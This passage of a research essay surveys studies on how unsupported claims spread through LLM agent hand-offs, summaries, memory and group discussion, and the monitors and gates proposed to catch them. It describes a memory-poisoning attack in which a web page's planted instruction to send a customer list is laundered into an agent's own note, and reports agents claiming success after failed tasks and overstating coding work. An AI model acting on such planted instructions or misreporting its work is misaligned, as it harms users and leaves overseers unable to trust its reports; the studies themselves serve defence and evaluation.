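In the Mythos 5 case, the operator supplied the false premise, but Opus 4.7 inferred its own from two true facts. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) cite the Opus 4.7 case and test the same kind of error on a large scale. They gave agents short feeds of social media posts about six news events. Each post was consistent with the source record, and none presented the rumour under test as established fact, but someone trying to mislead had chosen and arranged the posts. An agent first wrote its own interpretation of the feed, then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

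Twelve of fourteen models accepted more than 65% of 1,090 rumours. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B at 55.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 42.4%. None of the fourteen is a current frontier model, so the rates may not apply to such models.

One feed concerned the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Its posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene near the start of the attack and later reported his death. Neither fact shows who died first, but the agent concluded that Merabet was the first victim and reported a confidence of 0.92 in its interpretation. It had mistaken his early place in the account for his place in the order of deaths. All five agents that read the feed accepted the rumour, as did another model that reviewed their work.

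Such reviews generally helped little. Groups of five agents deciding by majority vote still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, as expected when all the voters read the same posts. A judge that saw both the original posts and the agents' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The judge was a small open model, so a stronger one might have done better. Asking two of the models to reason step by step raised their acceptance by 3 and 7 percentage points, perhaps because extra reasoning can elaborate a plausible link without testing it.

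Hu and colleagues also examined how individual posts affected the verdicts of six open models. Removing the post that was most persuasive by itself reversed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of the misleading feeds, compared with 4.8% for a randomly chosen post. But adding that post to ordinary coverage of the same event did not consistently make models more likely to judge the rumour true. The post's influence depended on the story around it, much as Mythos 5's interpretation of a certificate depended on whether it had already concluded that it was in a simulation.

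### The Grounded Monitor

A persuasive post may be persuasive because it is good evidence, so influence alone can't identify an unsupported conclusion. Hu and colleagues therefore built the Grounded Monitor, which checks whether any single post would establish the claim. A separate model gives each post one of four labels:

- "grounds", if the post would make the claim certainly true, provided the post is accurate;
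- "abductive", if it makes the claim plausible but needs some further premise;
- "undermines", if it is evidence against the claim;
- "irrelevant", if it has no bearing on the claim.

The monitor then scores how strongly the feed promotes the claim. It adds the first two counts, subtracts the third, divides by half the number of posts (rounded up), and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if this score is at least 0.5 and no post has the label "grounds".

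Hu and colleagues use the example of a claim that an airport has closed. Suppose a feed has seven posts, of which five describe delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers, and two are irrelevant. Five divided by four is more than 1, so the score is capped at 1, and the alarm goes off because an airport can have all these problems while open. If one post quoted an official notice of the closure, the alarm would not go off.

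When the alarm goes off, the agent receives a warning that the posts are merely consistent with the claim. The team tested this on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an agent as correct if it accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on feeds with real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on feeds regenerated with fictional names.

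These gains are less impressive than they look. Agents with the monitor also gained the option to answer "uncertain", and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that option from the effect of the warning. An agent that accepted no claims would have scored 66%, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored 68% to 77% on the fictional versions, and each scored lower on the originals. The labelling model found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims, so the monitor must often have warned agents against correct claims.

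The migration example shows two limits of the design. The inference that a table is missing needs both the list of eleven names and the user's figure of twelve, so the monitor would label each "abductive" and warn against a sound inference. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to check conclusions that rest on several posts, but it would still treat each post as accurate. If true, "Migration complete" would by itself establish that the migration was complete, so the monitor would label it "grounds" and raise no alarm.

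## How unsupported claims pass through hand-offs, summaries and memory

When several agents each shorten what the last one wrote, a guess can reach the next agent worded as a finding, such as "Migration complete", even though nobody lied or made anything up.

Contamination occurs when an unsupported claim enters a later agent's context as though it were established. A hallucination, which is a false or unfounded statement made by a model, leads to contamination only when another agent, or the same agent after compaction, reads it and takes it as settled. Contamination can happen without bad intent, unlike poisoning, in which somebody plants a false claim on purpose. Agents that disagree openly aren't contaminating each other, since anyone who reads both claims can see that the question is unsettled.

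A contaminating claim can be true. Suppose the sub-agent checked eleven tables, guessed that the twelfth was fine, and was right. An agent that later reads "Migration complete" believes something true, but with more confidence than the checks justified. Over many migrations some of these guesses will be wrong, and the later agent can't tell which.

### From "one not checked" to a stored fact

A more careful sub-agent than the one in the original example might run the script and then list the tables in the new database. It finds eleven, but its database account can't read the part where the twelfth should be.

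1. The sub-agent reports, "Eleven tables listed, one not checked." The script's log and the query result stay in its own context window, so the orchestrator never gets the raw output.
2. The orchestrator writes a status update: "Migration looks complete." The unchecked table has gone, and only the word "looks" remains of the doubt.
3. Compaction shortens the update to "Migration complete", which removes the hedge.
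4. A memory tool stores "The company's records are in the new database" for later sessions. This removes the source, because the entry names neither the sub-agent nor the date.

A month later, another agent has to decide whether to wipe the old server. It finds the stored fact and wipes the server. After that, no one can compare the two databases any more to check the fact.

The second step probably does the most harm, because a reader of "looks complete" knows to be careful but not where to look. With "one not checked", the reader could run the missing query in seconds.

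### How quickly hedges disappear

In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a 195-word news article about library renovations along a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with the same instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. Over 100 chains, an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges had a half-life of one relay, while the statements they qualified often persisted. The article contained only two hedges, so the exact rate means little.

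In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain, and scored their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 relays they all ended close to 4.4. Relaying therefore made the overconfident versions less assertive as well as making the tentative ones more so. An agent at the end of such a chain sees a moderately confident claim regardless of how strong the evidence was.

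A single hand-off can strip the caveats from a claim if space is short. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios for *Facts Without Rules* that mix facts the next agent needs with remarks that qualify them, such as "not confirmed" or "do not include in the final report". A judge model scored how well each item survived the hand-off, from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact).

| Model | Remarks, ordinary hand-off | Remarks, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
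|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Under the 25-word limit, 25% to 39% of the remarks disappeared completely, but none of the facts did. The study is mainly about privacy, and these scores combine hedges with remarks about who may see a fact, so hedges alone might survive more or less often than the scores suggest.

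Wang and colleagues tested whether models drop such remarks because they read them as framing rather than substance. Relabelling the same remarks as instructions hardly changed how many survived. The researchers also ran chains of three hand-offs. When each agent received everything the previous one had written, the further loss was small and possibly zero. When each agent could recall only part of that text, the remarks' average score fell by another 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek.

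### Summaries of summaries

An agent that compacts its context several times usually writes each summary partly from the previous one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance in 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. The rules of each world fit into 300 characters, and an agent that knows them nearly always wins. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left a 300-character note for the next.

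All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain had reached the level the single agent reached after about four. Guesses about what had ended earlier rounds built up in one chain's notes, and later agents had no record to check them against.

Liu then varied the conditions one at a time. When each new agent received the complete record, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. When agents still received only 300 characters but the writer of each note could read all the earlier rounds, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds with the largest losses. Most of the damage therefore came from writing notes from earlier notes instead of from the rounds themselves. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and what was still open, changed little.

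These worlds are tiny, and a real agent's record may not fit into one context window. Still, the result suggests a simple change to compaction. The harness can keep the old logs on disk and have the model write each new summary from them rather than from the last summary.

### Errors that change form

A bare figure that has lost its hedge is still easy to look up. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied what happens when later agents build on it. Their pipeline has four agents:

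- a Researcher copies figures from company filings;
- an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from those figures;
- a Writer turns the results into a short narrative;
- a Reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency, without seeing the filings.

Each agent receives only its predecessor's text. In one example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when it was $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chains, and the Reviewer approves the reasoning.

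Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions, most of them shifted by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the Researcher's text and 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared figures with the correct ones caught 91.9% in the Researcher's text and 67.1% in the final report. Both checks missed 23.7% in the final report. Some of those may not have appeared there at all, since only 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report in a separate run without any checks.

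They describe the process as a Markov model, in which an error's next state depends only on its present one. The four states are raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. To estimate the transitions, they put a gate at each hand-off, a program that compares figures with reference values and passes corrections on. The share of errors that a gate misses is its escape probability s, and an error's chance of surviving the whole pipeline is

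s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. The table gives all percentages as shares of the 346 planted errors.

| Hand-off | Still in the text | Flagged by the gate | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to Writer | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% |

The rise in escape probability from 24.6% to 89.3% overstates how much harder errors become to catch. By the last hand-off, only about a quarter of the false figures were still in the text. The gate flagged roughly two in five of those, compared with nearly four in five at the first hand-off.

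Multiplying the probabilities is also a mistake, because it assumes that each gate's rate holds for the errors that escaped the earlier gates. In fact, the later gates mostly flagged the same errors again. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors, and the other two caught only five of the remaining 85. That left 80 errors that escaped every gate, compared with the roughly 37 that the formula predicts.

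### Where to put a check

These corrections strengthen the case for checking early. The three gates were the same program and missed the same kinds of errors, so repeating it added almost nothing. The first gate ran once on each of 140 questions and found 261 errors, nearly two per run. The other two gates found five more in 280 runs, or one every 56 runs. A designer with the budget for a second check should choose a different kind.

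With gates at every hand-off, 68.6% of the reports contained none of the planted errors, compared with 18.6% when nobody checked. With a single gate after the Reviewer, the figure was 20.0%, and Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether anyone checks. But that final gate could detect errors and not correct them, so it could hardly have changed the reports. Their matching program had still found two-thirds of the errors at that stage. An end check that could send a report back would do much better than theirs.

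All the planted errors entered at the Researcher's step, which also favours the first gate. Only a later gate can catch an error the Analyst makes, such as dividing the wrong way round. The gates also had the correct values to compare against, which an ordinary pipeline has only if it keeps the filings. In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the next agent removed the false figure without replacing it with the correct one.

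It seems safest for an agent to check a claim while the raw output behind it is still available and before anyone builds on it. In the migration, the orchestrator should do this when it reads "one not checked" and can still have the twelfth table checked under another account. A second check should come just before the company switches off the old database, because the database can't be recovered afterward.

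### A chain in which errors weakened

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report almost the opposite result in *Hallucination Cascade*. They had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B answer questions on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, in 500 chains of two or three agents. They split each answer into individual claims and scored the claims' support from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last.

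They also followed individual unsupported claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, deleted 11.4% and made only 7.3% worse.

Several differences in design could explain the disagreement:

- Each agent in Cascade saw the original question and every earlier answer, whereas each agent in Snowball saw only its predecessor's text.
- The Cascade topics are textbook knowledge, so a later model could correct an error from memory. No model remembers a company's exact costs well enough to notice a plausible wrong figure.
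- The errors in Cascade were the models' own, and some were probably easy to spot. Singh and Pawar planted theirs.

The Cascade result is also weaker than it looks. Each model's average score in the main runs equals the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek second and LLaMA third. Some of the fall in scores may therefore have occurred only because LLaMA scores better than GPT-5.3. When Jamshidi and colleagues put GPT-5.3 last, the final score was about 0.33. That is still below the 0.42 GPT-5.3 got when it went first, so part of the improvement seems real.

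The score also counts any claim that matches no reference fact as unsupported, so an agent can improve its score by leaving out true details. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769, which fits this explanation.

The two studies' findings are closer than their titles suggest, since about two-fifths of the false figures in Snowball disappeared without any gate. Snowball is the better guide for the migration because a later agent has no information about tonight's copy beyond what it reads, which is usually a single message.

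### Memory that turns remarks into facts

Memory products for agents read a conversation and store short facts from it for later sessions. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two of them, mem0 and LangMem, with a tentative remark that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to admin. Both products rewrote the remark as a flat statement of Alice's status every time, while a control that stored messages word for word never did.

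This can cause harm even without an attacker. In one test, Alice really had been an admin but later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and an agent that relied on them approved none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the agent wrongly approved 11 of the 16 with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

Kwon then put the false claim directly into five models' prompts, varying the wording. When the prompt simply stated "Alice's clearance is admin", every model approved 81% of requests. Attributing the claim to a user made little difference except with Claude Haiku, whose approval rate fell to 47%. Adding "probably" cut approvals to zero for the two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. The models responded more to how confident the sentence sounded than to who had said it. Schuster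 and colleagues found that the named source mattered a good deal, but their models had to choose between two conflicting tables, while Kwon's had only one claim.

Labelling the memory "unverified" helped some models and not others. Telling the models to distrust it stopped the wrong approvals, but they then refused to decide even when the memory was right. All three models tested made the right decision every time when they had a second source, a staff directory, to compare with the memory. The directory in the test was always correct, which a real one may not be.

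Stored inferences cause the same problem. Some agents write notes, called reflections, on why an attempt failed and read them before the next attempt. A reflection such as "the copy failed because the account lacked permission" is usually a guess. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping inferred memories apart from raw observations. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system whose stored format did not distinguish what an author had said from what the system had inferred, and the system presented both with equal confidence in its answers.

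A stored claim can also seem to be confirmed by a copy of itself. He and Yu (2026) point out in *Stored Is Not Supported* that an agent may retrieve a claim, include it in a new summary and store that summary, leaving two records that agree. Stored permissions are especially risky. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a finding that models writing to memory record permissions nobody granted, even when nobody is attacking the system.

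### Laundering on purpose

Attackers can exploit the same rewriting. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives an example in which a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. An agent reads the page and saves a note in its own words. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note, which looks like its own advice. Louck also describes attacks in which a trusted tool returns text that the attacker wrote, or the attacker plants several items that seem to confirm each other.

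Louck proves that two common kinds of defence must fail against such laundering. One checks a stored item's content, and the other checks a record of its origin that depends on the text. A paraphrase can change the wording and break the link to the web page while keeping the instruction. A defence that checks only the wording and the link then can't distinguish the note from a harmless one. The proof is an exhaustive computer check of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions.

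Louck's alternative labels each item at the moment of storage by the channel it arrived through, and gives anything derived from an untrusted item the same low label. The agent can't take a consequential step based on such an item unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that step. In tests on eight models, laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time with either no defence or content scoring, 47% with derivation records and never with Louck's labels. A defence that tracks what data may be used for also failed 68% of the time. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that Louck had set up that defence to treat retrieved memory as trusted, so the result doesn't cover every defence of that kind.

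The labels would do little about honest mistakes. If the harness counts the sub-agent as a trusted tool, its report of "Migration complete" gets a trusted label even if nobody checked the twelfth table. Louck's design also controls only actions, so an agent could still repeat a false memory to the user.

### Agents that report success after failing

The reliability of a completion report depends on how often agents claim success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the recorded state of the system in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents ran on models from late 2025 and early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks.

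These rates can replace the one in the earlier migration calculation, which assumed that the sub-agent reports success after 30% of failed runs. At 45%, its message would raise the probability of a complete migration from 0.70 to only 0.83, compared with 0.99 at 3%.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the result, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani cautions that one setting can't prove this, since telecom tasks differ in other ways.

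Results were worse on a second benchmark, where agents using older models operated apps for email, payments and shopping. For two of the four agent designs, 75.8% of the failed runs that ended with an explicit status ended with "success". The other two designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their reports gave no information about whether a run had succeeded.

Asking another model to review the run didn't help much. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

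Coding agents make similar claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it catalogued overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent had to ensure that every table in a database migration got the same indexes (structures that speed up searches). After two tests passed, the agent announced "All tasks complete", but when a table already had a certain kind of key, the agent's code stopped before adding the indexes. The tests evidently didn't cover that condition.

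All of these agents reported to users or a log, not to an orchestrator. Slack's figures are closer to that case, since they cover findings that specialist agents send to a Director. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A false report from a sub-agent can therefore reach the user with the orchestrator's apparent endorsement.

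*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures of this sort into 14 types in three groups. The first group covers faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles. The second covers misalignment between agents, including withholding information or ignoring what another agent said. The third covers verification failures, including stopping too early and checking incompletely or wrongly. The chain from "one not checked" to a wiped server involves the last two groups, because the orchestrator dropped information it had received and nobody compared the databases.

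### Full traces or short reports

Two companies published conflicting advice about hand-offs in June 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents should share full traces (everything they read, did and decided), not just messages. In its example, one sub-agent builds the background for a clone of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. Neither sees the other's choices, so the pieces don't match. Cognition recommended using a single agent that works through the task in order, with a separate model to compress the history when it grows too long.

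In its post on its research system, Anthropic defended sub-agents but warned of a "game of telephone" when every result passes through the orchestrator. It recommended that sub-agents save their work to files or other storage outside the conversation and send back a short reference. This keeps the orchestrator's context short and lets a later agent open the original instead of relying on a retelling.

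Later experiments support parts of both positions. Liu found no loss when each new agent received the complete record, which favours Cognition. But most of the benefit remained when only the writer of the note could read the record. The next agent therefore needn't read everything as long as the note's writer can summarise from the original, which stored files make possible.

Having a full trace doesn't guarantee that a model will interpret it correctly either. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that models can struggle to use even complete messages, and that a compact message sometimes works as well as an exchange of questions and answers. Mythos 5 mistook the open internet for a simulation even though it had its own full trace in its context.

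Anthropic's method is better at preserving a file's content than at keeping the orchestrator's beliefs about that content accurate. If the sub-agent saves its log and sends back "Migration complete" with a link, the orchestrator may never open the log. The message "eleven tables listed, one not checked" would be only a few words longer and would give the orchestrator a reason to open it.

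## Agreement and trust among groups of agents

In a chain, a claim passes only from each agent to the next. Many systems instead let agents post to a shared forum, read one another's answers and revise their own. A claim can then return to the agent that made it, in another agent's words, and look like confirmation. Agents can also see how many others agree, and may start to treat that number as evidence.

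Suppose four agents with a shared forum are handling the company's migration. One sees the script exit cleanly and posts "Migration complete". A second posts a plan for switching off the old database, and a third a draft announcement to staff. When the first agent next reads the forum, it sees that three agents have posted as if the migration were finished, although none of them has listed the tables. The fourth agent has listed them and found eleven, so it now has to contradict the other three.

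### Conformity

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choice without influencing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A reader could easily mistake matches like these for agreement reached through discussion.

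Agents also give up correct answers after reading wrong ones. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, measured this on 40 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems. Gemini 3 Flash got 90% right alone and 72.5% after reading wrong answers from four peers. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 77.5% to 57.5%, and GPT-5-mini from 82.5% to 77.5%, a difference of only two questions. The peers gave no reasons, so their answers were the only new information the models had.

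### How a false consensus forms

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines false consensus in a measurable way. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. The agent that planned the shutdown adopted "Migration complete" even if it never repeated the words, because its plan depended on the claim. A claim's coverage is the average probability that an agent in the group has adopted it. The group has reached a false consensus when coverage rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

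Their model of how a claim spreads resembles models of infectious disease:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))].

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t.
- β is the chance that a message from one adopter leads a reader to adopt the claim.
- δ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim in a given round.
- The product ∏ runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads.

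When agents read one another directly, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 fit the team's data best. With these values, if one of five agents starts with a false claim, the formula gives coverage of 49% after one round and 78% after two. In the other arrangements, δ was between 0 and 0.02, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim unprompted.

A claim that few agents hold will grow if βρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how densely the agents are connected. When all n agents read one another, ρ equals n − 1. It is positive only if messages can travel in a loop, so it is zero in a strictly one-way chain. A false claim can still reach the end of such a chain, but it can't come back and reinforce itself. Xie and colleagues treat the condition as a rough guide, not a calibrated prediction.

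One study tested six software frameworks for building agent groups, two for each of three arrangements: chains, stars (where workers communicate through a central agent) and meshes (where agents read one another directly). The first agent's standing instructions included an outdated notice about a data-source migration. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted it, including in some groups that had a reviewer.

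An agent has good reason to believe its own instructions, so this gave the false claim an unusual advantage. When the team inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final product in most settings. Adding phrases that made the claim sound official, such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", raised the rate to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI.

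Xie and colleagues also report that late corrections face more resistance. They measure this by counting the rounds of false material produced before the correction, which rose from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 at step 6. Any delay would raise that count, so it shows that agents have more to undo but doesn't show that they are less willing to undo it.

The proposed remedy is a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into single claims. It compares these with a record of confirmed claims, passes on those that the record supports, and returns those that contradict it to the sender. It either checks the remaining claims or forwards them with a tag marking them as uncertain. In tests on three frameworks, asking agents to review their own work kept the false claim out of the final product in 32% of runs. The program did so in 89% of runs in its fastest mode and 94%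 in its strictest. Each usable, clean result took about 12,700 tokens with self-review, 21,200 in the fastest mode and 57,600 in the strictest.

When the team removed the program's power to block messages, the program succeeded in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no defence. Detecting a false claim therefore helped little unless something stopped the claim from circulating. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the team had built for the purpose, which a company in the middle of a migration would not have.

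### How the arrangement of agents matters

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared five arrangements of agents on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. The study used nine models and gave each arrangement the same computing budget.

| Arrangement | Who communicates | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
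|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody; software joins the outputs | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator with agents, plus some peers | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | Orchestrator with each agent | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation independent agents' failures to coordinate caused. It doesn't mean that they made seventeen times as many mistakes. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, so the failure rate was only 1.18 times as high. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures such as efficiency, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success.

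Cross-checking seemed to help. Groups in which agents or an orchestrator cross-checked results had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents had 4.6% more. The independent agents were at a particular disadvantage because the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The effect on completed tasks varied widely. Centralised groups did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but 50.3% worse on a planning game where each step depends on the last.

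An orchestrator can stop a worker's error from spreading, but it can also spread its own. When Xie and colleagues gave the false notice to the central agent in LangGraph, every agent adopted it, whereas a notice given to a worker reached only 9.7%. In CrewAI the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A designer who can add only a few checks should probably use them on what the orchestrator tells the other agents.

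### The lying scout

In August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments that test whether models trust other agents too much or too little. In the first, a listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on four scouts, which are scripts and not models, to report on different parts of the world, such as the speed of one route. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a source might be unreliable.

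The scouts' areas partly overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report. The researchers compared each model with a policy that trusts every report and with one that knows which scout is lying. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two policies, and this ranking held in four scenarios. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

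### The fact that only one agent knows

The opposite behaviour helps in the second experiment, where groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then choose one. The facts that all four agents share favour the wrong option, but individual agents hold other facts that should be enough to show the right one is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile and have used it to study human groups since the 1980s.

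Over 400 rounds per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in Mythos 5 groups and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of other models. There were only two options, so the other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the questions were easy for an agent that had the full information.

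An agent may never mention a fact that only it knows, or the others may hear the fact and keep to the apparent consensus. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, separated these two failures using 65 tasks in which agents hold different facts. In one task, four agents choose an evacuation route. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge.

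Across the fifteen models tested, all older than Mythos 5, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had every fact. When the researchers made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on a subset of 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. Most of the failure therefore came from agents not sharing facts, rather than from agents disbelieving what others told them.

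Larger groups made this worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks differed between sizes. GPT-4.1 agents told to share everything were still only 47% accurate on three of the tasks. A short procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 17% or less to between 73% and 80% for the three models tested.

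Telling one member to play the dissenter raised the scores of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49% but lowered those of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%.

### Why one level of trust cannot fix both

Making an agent more sceptical of other agents could protect it from the lying scout, but would also make it quicker to dismiss the one group member who knows the decisive fact. Making it more trusting would help both that member and the liar. Anthropic concludes that turning "a simple dial" to fix one failure would worsen the other.

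Bayes' rule leads to a similar conclusion for the migration. Suppose an orchestrator reads that three agents consider the migration complete and one says a table is missing. If it treats all four as independent and gives each the same reliability r, the evidence favours the three by

[r / (1 − r)]².

The odds are 81 to 1 if r is 0.9 and 2.25 to 1 if r is 0.6. At 0.5, the orchestrator gives no weight to any agent's report. At any setting above 0.5, it sides against the lone agent, even though that agent is the only one that looked at the tables.

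The orchestrator needs to know whether the other agents could have seen the same thing. In the scout experiment, honest scouts report on the same routes as the liar and contradict it directly. In the hidden-fact experiment, only one agent has the decisive fact, so the others don't contradict it and disagree only with the conclusion it supports. An agent could therefore discount a report when others who examined the same thing disagree, and take a lone report seriously when nobody else has looked. By that rule, the list of eleven tables should outweigh three posts based on a clean exit.

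Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so the two kinds of failure are not a strict trade-off. The teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) seem to have been less discriminating. They fell 6.3% to 41.1% short even when told which member was the expert, because they compromised instead of following that member. Compromising also made them harder for a hostile member to mislead.

The rule about who has looked fails if a liar invents a fact that nobody else can check. People often deal with this by remembering who has been right before, but Anthropic notes that agents enter a group with no reputation to lose.

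### Learning from a track record

Zhou and colleagues designed Epistemic Context Learning to give agents such a memory. The model first sees only how its peers answered earlier questions, usually five, and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. It then receives that summary with the new question and the peers' new answers. The earlier answers aren't marked right or wrong, so the model has to judge them itself.

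The stages are separate because models that saw everything at once mostly ignored the history. Zhou and colleagues had trained small models with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, then swapped their roles for the final question. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models had been judging the latest answers rather than the peers' records.

The main test used four peers. Before the new question, one had always been right and the other three had always been wrong. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when the peers gave answers without reasons. In the last column, the peer with the perfect record got the new question wrong.

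| Model | Without the record | With the record | Trusted peer errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash got 85.6% right without peers, so misplaced trust cut its accuracy nearly in half. GPT-5-mini gained least from the record and lost least when the trusted peer erred.

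These models gave too much weight to a peer's record of five right answers out of five. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone with no prior view of the peer's reliability should put the probability that its sixth answer is right at (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86%. A model that is right 90% of the time when working alone should therefore give its own answer slightly more weight than such a peer's.

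Zhou and colleagues added the model's independent answer to the second stage. On the GPQA questions, with every peer wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 47.5% to 55.0%, still below the 72.5% it scored without any record and far below the 90% it scored alone.

The peers in this test were also unusually easy to tell apart. When the peers were four ordinary models of differing ability, the gains were mostly smaller and some models did slightly worse. A sub-agent's record on other jobs may also be weak evidence about the current one. An agent that correctly reported ten small migrations could still misreport the first one that involves a table it has no permission to read.

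### When discussion corrects errors

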